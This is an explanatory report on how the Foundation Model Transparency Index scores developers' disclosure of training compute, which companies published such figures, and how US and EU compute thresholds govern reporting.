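# Training compute disclosure in the Foundation Model Transparency Index

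## What does the indicator ask developers to disclose?

The Foundation Model Transparency Index (FMTI) scores how much AI companies tell the public about their foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots, coding assistants and image generators. Researchers at Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) began it in October 2023 with colleagues at MIT and Princeton, and further editions followed in May 2024 and December 2025. The team scores companies on 100 indicators, according to the project's home page, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). Each indicator is a yes-or-no question about one kind of information, such as the size of the training data or the terms of use, and a company earns one point for each yes.

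The first two editions had a single indicator, compute usage, for the amount of computation a developer used to build its model, and the 2025 edition has two. Compute disclosure therefore accounts for only one or two points in a hundred, so readers can infer almost nothing from a company's overall score about whether it has published this number.

The researchers score only each company's flagship model. In 2023 they chose it themselves, based on how prominent and capable it was. In 2025 participating companies chose it in consultation with the researchers. Two members of the team score every indicator independently, then settle their differences by discussion. The two scorers agreed on 85.2% of the 1,000 scores in the first edition (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2023, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*) and 89.4% of the 1,300 in the third (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025, *The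 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*).

Companies see their scores before publication and can contest them. Eight of the ten did so in 2023, for an average gain of 1.25 points. That year the team accepted only information that was already public. Since 2024 it has asked companies to fill in a report, which it then publishes, so a company can earn a point by including the missing number in its report. In 2025 seven companies submitted reports and the team compiled the other six. Company responses that year raised scores by an average of 9.71 points.

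A developer earns the point for disclosing its model's training compute, whether it used 10^23 operations or a thousand times as many. The scorers check that the figure is present and in the required form, but the published method doesn't include a step for auditing it.

### Training compute, FLOP and FLOP/s

*Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) defines training compute as the total number of operations a computer performs to train a model. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format computers use for fractions. FLOP/s measures speed, the number of these operations a chip performs each second. People use the spelling "FLOPS" for both, which causes much confusion.

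A training run's compute is the number of chips multiplied by their peak speed, their utilisation and the running time. Utilisation is the share of peak speed that a run achieves, which is below 100% because chips spend part of their time waiting for data. A chip with a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP/s and 40% utilisation performs 10^15 × 0.4 × 86,400, or about 3.5 × 10^19 FLOP, in a day (86,400 seconds). Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on AI models, calculated a total of about 7 × 10^18 FLOP for a small language model with an encoder and a decoder. The chip above would finish that in about five hours. A run of 5 × 10^25 FLOP, the figure in the Index's own example, would occupy about 16,000 such chips for 90 days.

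The scorers themselves seem to have once mistaken a speed for an amount of compute. In Stanford CRFM's *IBM* (2024), the second edition's report on the company's Granite model, IBM earned the compute usage point for "120+120 TFLOPs". A teraFLOP is 10^12 FLOP, so the chip above could perform 240 of them in less than a second. The number looks like a speed per chip in each of two training phases. If so, the 256 chips and 2,208 hours that IBM gives elsewhere in the report imply a total of roughly 2.4 × 10^23 FLOP, a billion times more than the figure that earned the point.

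### The wording of 2023

The original indicator is the question "Is the compute required for building the model disclosed?" Bommasani and colleagues explain in an appendix what counts as a yes. The developer should state the amount in a suitable unit, normally FLOP, to one significant figure, such as 5 × 10^25. It need not break the total down by phase, but it should make clear whether the total covers only one run of the model or also includes further runs, the tuning of hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate, which developers fix before a run), the training of other models that help in the process, or other uses of compute. The 2024 edition kept this wording.

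The indicator requires only one significant figure, so a developer that reports 5 × 10^25 could have used anything from 4.5 to 5.5 × 10^25, and one that reports 1 × 10^25 could have used up to 1.5 × 10^25. However, a developer doesn't earn the point by giving an upper bound or figures from which a reader could calculate the total. In 2023, Stability AI earned points for disclosing the number and type of its chips and the duration of training, but not the point for compute usage. Bommasani and colleagues were surprised that no company had stated its total precisely enough, given that several had published enough for an estimate or an upper bound.

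The Foundation Model Transparency Index justifies its compute indicators largely on environmental grounds. It connects them with the cost and energy use of building foundation models, and the two works it cites for compute usage itself are both about the energy and carbon footprint of machine learning. It also argues that a model's ingredients, including compute, are important predictors of its capabilities and risks. By 2025, Wan and colleagues had added further reasons: the scale of spending on compute, the demand for new data centres and power, and the geopolitics of chips.

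In the 2023 index, the indicator belongs to the compute subdomain, along with indicators for development duration, compute hardware, hardware owner, energy usage, carbon emissions and broader environmental impact.

### The split of 2025

Wan and colleagues left only nine of the 100 indicators unchanged in the third edition of the Index. They split compute usage into two indicators, one for the final training run and one for all compute used to build the model, including experiments. They also added an indicator on how the company allocates compute internally. The project's GitHub repository contains the full specification. The published company reports, such as Stanford CRFM's *IBM Transparency Report*, show the criteria beside each answer, along with a made-up example of a disclosure that would earn the point.

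| 2025 indicator | What it asks | Invented disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Compute usage for final training run | How much compute went into the run that produced the finished model | 5 × 10^25 FLOP, measured by the Frontier Model Forum's guidance |
| Compute usage including R&D | How much compute the whole project took, counting experiments as well as the final run | 7 × 10^26 FLOP, measured by the same guidance |
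| Internal compute allocation | What share of the compute each team involved in the model received | Safety 15%, pre-training 60%, post-training 15%, infrastructure and reliability 5% |

Both usage indicators keep the unit and the precision of one significant figure from 2023. The developer should now also describe how it measured the amount, which can be an estimate. The figure for the final run should cover the training of the final model "across all model stages". The R&D figure also includes the experiments that led up to that training, such as hyperparameter searches. A company with no clear division between teams may estimate its internal allocation from the past year's use.

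In the invented examples, the R&D total is 14 times the figure for the final run. Under the 2023 wording, a developer could have earned its point by reporting either number, as long as it made the scope clear. A reader comparing two companies might therefore have been comparing a single run at one with a whole research programme at the other. There is little real data on this gap. Epoch AI compared R&D spending on compute with spending on final runs at MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers that listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. The ratios differed between the companies, and Epoch AI could not determine why with three data points in total.

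IBM earned credit in 2025 by multiplying a measured throughput of 6.8 × 10^17 FLOP per chip-hour by 832,102 chip-hours to get 5.66 × 10^23 FLOP. The measured throughput already accounts for utilisation, so nobody has to estimate it. IBM also reports 768 chips and a duration of 120 days. If all the chips had run without pause, they would have used 2.2 million chip-hours, far more than the 832,102 in IBM's calculation. The chips may have been idle for much of that time, or IBM may have used fewer of them at some stages. The scorers still gave IBM all the points, and the criteria don't require a company's answers to be consistent with one another.

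### What the wording leaves open

The scope of "all model stages" depends on what counts as a stage. Elsewhere, the 2025 criteria define a stage as "each identifiable step that constitutes a substantive change to the model", but this definition leaves some cases unclear.

In reinforcement learning, the model produces answers and the developer adjusts it towards those that score well. The sample answer for the model stages indicator lists reinforcement learning from human feedback as a stage, so the compute that updates the model belongs in the final-run figure. But the method also uses compute to generate the answers, and often to train and run a separate reward model that grades them. The 2023 notes listed reward models as something a total might include. The 2025 notes on energy still mention them, but the 2025 notes on compute usage do not.

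Synthetic data is harder to classify. When a developer uses one model to write training text for another, generating the text doesn't change the model being built, so on a strict reading it is not a stage. It could fall under the R&D figure because it is part of building the model, but the criteria for that figure refer to experiments, and producing a training set is not really an experiment.

Distillation raises a similar problem. The developer trains a model to imitate a larger one, the teacher, whose own training may have taken far more compute. The Index's model dependencies indicator awards a point for naming the models from which a model derives, including any teacher, and the method used. But the criteria don't specify whether either total should include the teacher's compute.

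The same goes for a base model that a company inherits and trains further. A total "across all model stages" could include the compute used to train the base model, or only the compute the new owner added. When Bommasani and colleagues scored BLOOMZ, a model derived from BLOOM, in 2023, they noted that BLOOM's documentation did not disclose the additional environmental impact of turning it into BLOOMZ, which suggests that they wanted the increment disclosed. The 2025 scorers were less strict about versions. IBM's flagship was Granite 3.3, but the final-run figure they accepted is for Granite 3.0 8B, and the R&D figure is for the whole Granite 3.0 family. Neither figure includes any compute IBM used to get from 3.0 to 3.3.

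These gaps used to matter less. According to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, pre-training, the first phase in which a model learns from a large amount of data, made up 90–99% of training compute when the EU drafted its AI Act. A developer who left out everything else could often still report a total that was correct to one significant figure. Distillation, synthetic data, reward models and reinforcement learning for reasoning can now use significant compute, so two developers with identical projects could report quite different totals and both earn the point.

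The sample answers cite guidance that fills some of the gaps in the criteria. It comes from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Developers may use another method if they describe it. The criteria don't cover low-precision arithmetic, in which chips work faster by storing each number in fewer bits. The Forum's *Issue Brief* on measuring training compute counts every operation the same, whether at 16 bits or 8. A developer that counted each 8-bit operation as half could report as little as half the compute for the same run. The Forum also excludes recomputation, which means repeating calculations to save memory. It gives separate totals to models that developers trained separately and never together, such as a chat model and its safety filter. By analogy, a teacher model would be left out of the count, though the Forum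 does not discuss teachers.

The Forum's guidance makes disclosures less complete and can make them less accurate. It excludes discarded versions and branches of a model, which are the kind of experiments the R&D indicator is meant to capture. A company that followed the guidance exactly, as the company in that indicator's sample answer claims to have done, would therefore leave out much of what the indicator is meant to cover. The Forum also accepts a rough method that multiplies chip-days by the chip's peak operations, without adjusting for utilisation. At 40% utilisation, this gives two and a half times the true count, so a run of 2 × 10^25 FLOP would be reported as 5 × 10^25, and either figure would satisfy the criteria.

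### When the developer does not have the information

Other parties hold some of the information the Index covers. For instance, a developer that rents chips from a cloud company may not know how much electricity the chips used. In 2025, Wan and colleagues therefore introduced a rule for several indicators that gives a developer the point if it discloses that it lacks the information and names the party it relies on for it. They also generally award the point when a contract forbids disclosure, if the developer is clear about the obligation.

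The rule for missing information does not apply to training compute. It appears in the notes on energy, carbon and water, but not in the notes on either compute usage indicator. The omission is reasonable because a developer that rents its chips still knows how many it rented, for how long and what it ran on them, and an estimate is enough to earn the point. Derived models are again the difficult case. A company that builds on another firm's model may not know how much compute the original took, and if the scorers wanted that amount included, the company could not earn the point by saying it didn't know.

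Explaining a refusal to disclose does not earn points. In Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report*, Google endorses the Forum's method and gives its reasons for withholding the numbers. The scorers noted the explanation and gave Google zero on both indicators.

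## Which developers have disclosed it, and why do others withhold it?

None of the ten companies in the 2023 edition earned the compute usage point. At least two of the fourteen in 2024, AI21 Labs and IBM, earned it. Of the thirteen in 2025, only IBM and Writer, a US company that sells language models to businesses, did. AI21 Labs reported 6.00 × 10^23 FLOP in 2024, and IBM reported 5.66 × 10^23 for its final run in 2025, both for small models. Wan and colleagues compared the 2025 scores with Epoch AI's estimates and found that the developers whose models probably took the most compute disclosed the least about it.

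### Why the scores rose in 2024

The 2024 scores rose largely because the index team began accepting new information from companies' own reports. The team approached 19 companies, and 14 filed reports. On average, each company published new information on 16.6 indicators. Compute was one of the topics that improved most. According to Stanford CRFM (2024), at least four companies shared compute information they had never made public, and several gave a FLOP count for the first time.

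The average score in the compute subdomain rose from 17% to 51%. That score also covers hardware, energy and emissions, so a company could raise it without disclosing its total training compute. One of the 2024 points for compute usage is also doubtful, since IBM seems to have earned it by reporting a chip's speed.

### AI21 Labs

Disclosure by AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, rose and then fell. Stanford CRFM's *AI21 Labs* (2024), the company's report on its Jurassic-2 model, marks all the compute information as new: the FLOP total, eight weeks of development, 768 Nvidia A100 chips and 2,048 Google TPU v4 chips, the two cloud companies that owned them, and ranges for energy and emissions.

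AI21 Labs' entry for compute usage contains only a number and its unit. The company did not make clear what the total covers, although the criteria required this, and the scorers still gave it the point. The scope matters because the total is low for the hardware. At their peak speeds of about 3.1 and 2.8 × 10^14 FLOP/s, the listed chips could have performed nearly 4 × 10^24 FLOP in eight weeks, and the reported total is about 15% of that. AI21 Labs may have used the chips for only part of the period or counted only one run.

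Stanford CRFM's *AI21 Transparency Report*, on AI21 Labs' Jamba 1.6 model, lists the answers to both compute usage questions and the training time question as "Not Disclosed". The company still names its cloud providers and says it used about 1,500 processors, roughly 60% from Nvidia and 40% from Google.

Outsiders can't easily estimate the total themselves. They can't calculate it from the chips and the running time, because AI21 Labs no longer discloses the time. The other common method is to multiply the number of parameters (the values a model learns in training) by the amount of training text. In 2024 the company reported training on 1.2 trillion tokens, or word fragments, but in 2025 it answered the question about data size with the size of the model, which has 398 billion parameters, of which 94 billion are active at a time.

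The company gave no reason for withholding the total. On environmental impact, it pointed to its cloud providers' sustainability programmes, reusing a passage from 2024. That year, the passage accompanied figures for energy and emissions.

### The 2025 results

Wan and colleagues rank training compute among the most opaque topics in the 2025 edition. The average score in the compute subdomain was 26%, and most of the points came from two companies.

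| Company | Weights of flagship | Who wrote the report | Compute disclosures that earned a point |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Open | Company | All nine, including both usage indicators |
| Writer | Closed | Company | All nine, including both usage indicators |
| DeepSeek | Open | FMTI team | Duration, hardware, provider, internal allocation |
| AI21 Labs | Open | Company | Hardware, provider |
| Meta | Open | Company | Provider, carbon emissions |
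| Amazon, Google | Closed | Company | Provider |
| Alibaba | Open | FMTI team | Provider |
| xAI | Closed | FMTI team | Provider |
| OpenAI | Closed | Company | None |
| Anthropic, Midjourney, Mistral | Closed | FMTI team | None |

Nine of the thirteen companies name their compute provider, the only compute indicator that more than half of the companies satisfy. Most of the nine give up little by disclosing it, because six are established technology firms that run their own clusters and are therefore their own providers. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure in 2024 but did not name a provider in 2025.

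IBM and Writer are also the only two companies that disclosed what their models cost, which gives a rough idea of how much compute goes into experiments. IBM reported spending $10 million on its Granite 3 8B model: $4 million on data processing, $2 million on hyperparameter searches, $2 million on the final pre-training run, and $2 million on post-training and related experiments. Excluding data, IBM spent $6 million, or 1.5 to 3 times the cost of the final model, depending on how much of the post-training money went to experiments. Writer reported about $6 million for compute and $1.5 million for R&D, a ratio of 1.25. Both ratios are far below the 14 in the Index's invented example. However, dollars are an imperfect stand-in for FLOP, and Writer's R&D money may have paid for things other than compute.

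Developers that release a model's weights don't necessarily disclose the compute used to train it. Of the thirteen flagship models, five have open weights, and IBM's is the only one of these with a disclosed compute total. Writer's is the only one among the eight closed models. Open developers score better on average across the Index, but Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta, which Wan and colleagues consider the most prominent of them, all scored in the bottom half.

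These three do publish much of what an outsider needs to estimate their training compute. Each released its weights, from which anyone can count the parameters, and disclosed the size of its training data. DeepSeek also disclosed its hardware and training time. Meta reported 7.38 million chip-hours on Nvidia H100s for its Llama 4 models combined. An H100 has a peak speed of about 10^15 FLOP/s, so at 40% utilisation this comes to roughly 10^25 FLOP. Secrecy is a poor explanation for omitting the total when readers can estimate it this closely. These developers may simply have seen no reason to calculate it. Meta, the only one of the three to file a report, did give less hardware information than before. The Index's 2024 entry lists 16,000 A100s, but for Llama 4 Meta named the type of chip and not the number.

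### How much of the decline is real?

The average score for the whole Index fell from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025, and the average for compute fell from 51% to 26%. The Index itself also changed substantially in 2025. More than half of the indicators were new, and many of the others were stricter. The Index team scored four companies (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI) for the first time, and wrote six of the thirteen reports itself using only public information.

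This last change is especially important for compute. The upstream part of the Index covers the resources that go into a model, and for 59% of its indicators, only companies that had written their own reports scored. Both usage indicators were in this group. Companies often disclose a FLOP total because somebody asks for it, as AI21 Labs did in 2024, but fewer were willing to answer in 2025. The team approached 23 companies and received seven reports, half as many as the year before. Microsoft, Nvidia, Apple and Cohere were among those that declined. One company said it did not see itself as an AI developer, another said its team was too busy, and a third said this kind of transparency was inappropriate for a business selling to enterprises. However, the three top scorers in 2025, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to enterprises.

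The change in reporting can't explain everything. The seven companies that Stanford CRFM (2025) lists as writing their own reports all received the question and a sample answer, yet five left out total training compute. Anthropic didn't write its own report, but it discussed the team's version with the researchers at length, so it could have supplied a number.

The 2025 criteria require developers to describe how they measured their compute, and the bare figure that AI21 Labs gave in 2024 would probably have failed this requirement. But AI21 Labs and Google gave no figure at all in 2025, so the stricter wording does not explain why they failed to score on this indicator.

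AI21 Labs is the clearest example of a real decline. It wrote its own report both times, but published a compute total the first time and withheld it the second. Mistral's decline is much harder to interpret. Its score for upstream disclosures fell from 15 points in 2024 to none in 2025, but in between the company stopped filing reports and its flagship changed from an open model to a closed one, so nobody can say how much of the fall came from a change in disclosure policy.

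IBM's disclosure of its compute total clearly improved, even as compute scores fell overall. It replaced what appears to be a chip speed with a documented calculation, though it scored a full point on the indicator in both years. Excluding IBM's doubtful earlier figure, AI21 Labs was at first the only company named here with a usable total, and the Index later gained totals from IBM and Writer. Overall compute scores fell because the Index lost other information, such as hardware and energy figures, and added companies that had disclosed little to begin with.

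### The reasons developers give

The best-known refusal predates the Index. In its March 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI withheld the model's training compute, size, hardware and data, citing competition and the safety implications of large models. Companies have since given versions of these two reasons, usually without much detail. In 2025, Anthropic gave the same sentence about protecting "competitive advantages and intellectual property" for 27 of the 100 indicators. Amazon acknowledged that it does not publish the information for 33.

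Google gives a more specific explanation, arguing that a FLOP count combined with the parameter count, a description of the architecture and a summary of the training data could give competitors an idea of its approach. It also says that "bad actors" could use the combination to work out further details, which it regards as a security risk.

The argument about combinations has some force. By a common rule of thumb, training compute is about six times the number of parameters multiplied by the number of tokens. A rival that knew two of these quantities could calculate the third and learn whether Google had trained a large model on relatively little text or a smaller one on a lot. But in 2025 Google disclosed neither the size of its model nor the size of its data, so a FLOP total to one significant figure would have left both unknown. The EU's AI Act requires developers to publish a summary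 of their training data, so Google may in future have less control over what rivals can combine with a compute total. The security argument is weaker, because Google does not explain how knowing the total would help anyone attack or copy a model.

Wan and colleagues acknowledge that developers invest heavily in compute, may see it as a main advantage over competitors, and may therefore withhold information about it as a deliberate strategy. But they argue that such pressures apply across the industry and so can't explain why IBM scored every upstream point while Midjourney and Mistral scored none. They attribute the difference largely to each company's own choices.

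That reply is stronger against the claim that disclosure is impossible than against the claim that it would harm a developer commercially. IBM's total is for a model with 8 billion parameters, and a competitor learns little of commercial value from it. A company at the frontier could lose more by revealing how much compute it needed to reach a given level of performance. None of the five Frontier Model Forum members in the 2025 edition disclosed a total, despite the Forum's guidance on calculating one. Wan and colleagues know of no evidence that the Forum coordinates what its members disclose, and suggest that the five want to avoid a very low score but have little to gain from a high one.

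On security, the authors point to a neighbouring indicator on how developers prevent theft of their models. Eight of the thirteen companies disclosed enough to satisfy it, including Anthropic and Google, which both cite security as a reason for withholding other information. The authors conclude that developers can describe their safeguards at this level of detail with little or no loss of security. A training compute figure seems less useful to an attacker than a description of safeguards, though the authors don't make that comparison.

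A developer that publishes its compute also gives outsiders a basis for estimating its energy use and emissions, which could expose it to legal claims about its environmental record. Google objects to publishing environmental figures because, it says, the industry has no standard method for them. Some companies instead publish the environmental footprint of an average question to a chatbot. Wan and colleagues object that this figure leaves out training, and that nobody can calculate the total impact of use without knowing how many questions people ask.

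The authors also argue that the information is useful outside research. To judge whether the spending will pay off, investors and customers need to know what a model cost to build, which outsiders find very hard to estimate. The authors don't expect market forces to make many of the most opaque topics more transparent, and they suggest that governments consider intervening.

### Anthropic's disclosures in 2026

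Anthropic scored zero on all nine compute indicators in 2025, but in September 2026 it published each team's share of its compute, which the Index's internal allocation indicator covers. These shares don't show how much compute the company used in total.

In December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, went further and reportedly wrote on X that most of the Claude models released that year were trained with less than 10^26 FLOP, a level that US rules have used as a threshold. This is a substantial disclosure for a company that had treated such numbers as proprietary.

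McCandlish's statement would still not earn the point under the 2025 criteria, which require the compute of the final model to one significant figure. "Less than 10^26" could mean 9 × 10^25 or a tenth of that. The scorers do tolerate some vagueness. In 2024 they accepted AI21 Labs' energy range of 570,000 to 760,000 kWh as reasonably precise, even though the first digit could have been 5, 6 or 7. They also accepted "2-300" tonnes of carbon dioxide, apparently reading it as 200 to 300. Unlike McCandlish's statement, however, both ranges have a lower limit.

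A statement about "most" models also does not show whether the flagship is included. The exceptions could well be the largest models, which are the most likely to be flagships.

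## Do the compute thresholds in law make the figures public?

No compute threshold in US or EU law obliges a developer to publish its training compute. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 (2023), the EU's AI Act (2024), California's SB 53 (2025) and New York's RAISE Act (2025) all use training compute thresholds to determine which models they cover, so a developer needs at least a rough figure for its own model. But only the EU explicitly requires the developer to report that figure, and the officials who receive it must keep it confidential. A confidential report earns no point on the Index, which counts only public information.

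| Rule | Threshold | What crossing it triggers | Who receives the compute figure | Does the public see it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (revoked January 2025) | 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data | Reports on training, security and safety tests | Possibly the Commerce Department, though the order did not list it | No |
| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | 10^25 FLOP | Notification, risk assessment and mitigation, incident reports, cybersecurity | European Commission | No |
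| EU AI Act, all general-purpose models | About 10^23 FLOP, as a guide | Technical documentation, copyright policy, summary of training data | AI Office and national authorities, on request | No |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 operations | Published safety information, incident reports | Nobody | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10^26 operations | Published safety information, incident reports | Nobody | No |

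### The US executive order

Biden signed the order on 30 October 2023, twelve days after the first edition of the Index came out. Section 4.2 (Federal Register, 2023) instructed the Commerce Department to collect reports from companies developing "dual-use foundation models", meaning models that could pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Until Commerce wrote its own technical definition, the requirement applied to models trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23.

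Companies had to report their training activities, who held the model's weights, how they protected those weights, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model do harm. Total training compute was not on the list. The phrase "any ongoing or planned activities" related to training is broad enough to include it, but a company could have complied without giving a number.

The order was more explicit about hardware. Owners of computing clusters with a capacity of 10^20 operations per second had to report each cluster's location and computing power. That capacity is equivalent to about 100,000 chips with a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP/s each. At 40% utilisation, such a cluster would take 29 days to perform 10^26 operations.

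In September 2024, Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a permanent reporting rule. Companies would have had to notify the Bureau every quarter if they were training a model or acquiring a cluster above the thresholds, according to *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws. *Commerce proposes new reporting requirement for advanced AI developers*, by the law firm Wilson Sonsini, notes that Commerce had by then already collected survey responses from major developers under the order. The Bureau had not finalised the rule when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, which removed the instruction the rule was meant to carry out. Section 4.2 of the order made no provision for publishing the reports, so the rule would probably not have made compute figures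 public even if it had been finalised.

### What the EU requires

Under Article 51 of the AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have "high impact capabilities", which brings it under the rules on systemic risk, the risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced models. The text on the European Commission's *Article 51* page, consolidated to 27 July 2026, still has the original threshold, although a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus had by then changed other parts of the Act.

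Article 52 requires the provider (the company that puts the model on the market) to notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model crossing the threshold or of learning that it will. The Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain that providers should estimate the total before they start the main pre-training run. The notification should give the amount to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP, and describe how the provider estimated it. The Commission can therefore learn how much compute a model will take before the public knows that the model exists.

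Article 52 also requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk, according to the European Commission's *Article 52* page. The list need not include compute figures, and readers can't safely infer even a minimum compute figure for a listed model. The Commission may add a model below 10^25 FLOP based on other criteria, or leave out a model above that threshold if the provider shows that the model poses no systemic risk.

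The Act separately requires providers to document general-purpose models of all sizes. The guidelines treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text, but they exclude narrow models such as speech transcribers. Annex XI, in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, requires the documentation to include the training time and the computing resources used in training, for example as a FLOP count. Under the European Commission's *Article 53*, providers must give the documentation to the Commission's AI Office and national authorities on request, and the recipients must keep it confidential.

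A voluntary code of practice contains a form for this documentation. Oliver and Bommasani (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Transparency Chapter*, specify a different level of precision for each recipient:

| Recipient | Training compute | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| AI Office | At least two significant figures | Days elapsed and chip-days, each to at least one significant figure |
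| National authorities | Order of magnitude, such as 10^24 | A range, such as 1–3 months |
| Companies building on the model | Nothing | Nothing |

The AI Office can therefore obtain a more precise figure than the Index requires, while the figure for national authorities would be too vague to earn a point. The code encourages signatories to consider publishing some or all of the documentation, but does not require them to.

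Withholding the number from companies that build on the model can make it hard for them to tell whether the Act treats them as providers. According to the guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model generally becomes a provider itself if the modification takes more than a third of the original training compute. Since the company may not know the original figure, the guidelines include a fallback threshold of a third of 10^25 FLOP if the original model has systemic risk, and a third of 10^23 FLOP if it doesn't.

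Models under a free and open-source licence are exempt from the documentation duty unless they have systemic risk. IBM's Granite models probably qualify, since IBM releases them under such a licence and reports total training compute far below 10^25 FLOP. IBM therefore probably doesn't have to give the regulator the figure it publishes. Larger developers must report their figures to the regulator but don't make them public.

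These duties began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. It can now demand information, order a model's withdrawal and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. Wan and colleagues finalised their 2025 scores before October that year, so the low scores for compute are only early evidence of whether the Act affects public disclosure. They do suggest that requiring providers to calculate their training compute is not enough to get it published.

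### How providers must count

The European Commission answers several questions that the Index leaves open. Its general principle is that providers should count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, and it gives examples of what to include and what they may leave out.

| Type of compute | Does it count towards the 10^25 FLOP? |
|---|---|
| Pre-training and fine-tuning | Yes |
| Generating private synthetic data, including discarded samples | Yes |
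| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No |
| Training a model whose weights the provider reuses or merges | Yes |
| Training the teacher model in distillation | No |
| Training reward models | No |
| Exploratory research and failed experiments | No |
| Safety tests and other evaluations | No |
| Recomputation to save memory | No |

If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, it must count the compute for all 100. By the same logic, it should count the compute used to generate answers during reinforcement learning, though the guidelines don't mention that case. An operation counts the same at 16-bit or 8-bit precision, as it does in the Frontier Model Forum's method.

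Because the count excludes teacher models, a developer could use 5 × 10^25 FLOP to train a large model that it never releases, distil it into a smaller one for 5 × 10^24, and stay below the threshold by selling only the smaller model. The developer would still have to count the compute used to generate any private training text that the large model wrote for the small one.

The guidelines also use two definitions of training compute. The broad one above applies to models with systemic risk and to calculating whether a model crosses the threshold. For other models, training compute means only the operations that directly contribute to updating the parameters, which leaves out generating synthetic data. The figures documented for a small model and a large one may therefore not be comparable.

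Providers may use any method they judge accurate to within 30% of the figure they report. If a provider reports 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP, the true figure could be anywhere from 1.6 to 3.0 × 10^25, so the second digit means little. A provider could also estimate 8 × 10^24 in good faith after using slightly more than the 10^25 threshold. The *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, from the EU's Joint Research Centre, discusses another problem, the difficulty of verifying training runs, including ones that developers don't declare.

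A provider that has followed these instructions has a figure in FLOP that covers the stages of training, and a description of the method. Publishing both would probably earn the Index's point for the final training run. It would not earn the point for R&D compute, because the Commission's method leaves out exploratory research and failed experiments.

### California and New York

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, including those used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Before releasing such a model, the developer must publish a report with details such as the model's intended uses, languages and restrictions. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and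 summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk. None of these documents has to include the amount of training compute.

SB 53 requires developers to publish a report only for models trained with more than 10^26 operations, so a report can still suggest that a model passed that threshold. But developers also publish similar reports on smaller models, and Anthropic has reportedly said that most of its 2026 releases fall below the threshold. A reader would need the developer to confirm that the law applied to a particular model, and even then would learn only that its training compute exceeded 10^26 operations.

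New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with the same 10^26 threshold, a minimum training cost of $100 million and a separate provision for distilled models. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after agreeing to amendments that brought it closer to California's law. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and, like SB 53, requires developers to publish how they manage safety but not how much compute they used.

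### Did the Index influence these rules?

Wan and colleagues write that policymakers incorporated the 2023 Index into the AI Act's transparency requirements and into the Foundation Model Transparency Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress. The dates give this claim little support for training compute. The European Parliament's draft of June 2023 already required developers to document computing power and training time, four months before the first Index. Executive Order 14110 doesn't mention the Index and came out twelve days after it, which would have left little time for the Index to affect the text.

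The Index has a firmer connection with the code of practice. Rishi Bommasani, a lead author of the Index, was vice-chair of the working group on transparency, and he and Nuria Oliver, the co-chair, signed the chapter that contains the form. Like the Index, the form requires a FLOP count to a set number of significant figures and a description of the method. For energy, it also allows a provider to state what information it lacks, which is similar to the 2025 Index's rule for missing information. The form was published in July 2025 and the 2025 Index in December, so either project could have influenced the other.

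### Is compute a good measure of risk?

Sara Hooker, who then led the research lab of the AI company Cohere, made the best-known case against these rules in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She argues that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, and that governments chose 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP without giving a good justification. One of her examples is Llama 3 8B, which outperformed the much larger Falcon 180B, released the year before. The smaller model took about 7 × 10^23 FLOP to train and the larger one about 4 × 10^24, by the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token. Hooker also notes that developers can improve a model after training by giving it tools or more time to reason, and that training compute thresholds don't account for these improvements.

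In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler accept that compute is an imperfect proxy, but defend it because developers can measure it easily and predict it before training, and because more compute produces more capable models on average. They would use a threshold only as a first filter. Crossing it should lead to notification and further tests, whose results should determine what precautions a developer must take. The EU's rules partly follow this approach, since a provider can argue that its model is less capable than its compute suggests, but the full set of duties applies while the Commission considers the argument.

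Hooker's objection is strongest when a filter misses a dangerous model. This becomes more likely as the compute needed to reach a given level of performance falls. Anson Ho and colleagues found in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) that it had halved about every eight months. EU negotiators agreed on a threshold of 10^25 FLOP in December 2023. If the trend continued, a developer could match the performance of a model at that threshold with about 4 × 10^23 FLOP by December 2026. Some of this decline is tolerable for a first filter if the largest models reach dangerous capabilities first, because regulators would then have some warning before smaller models caught up.

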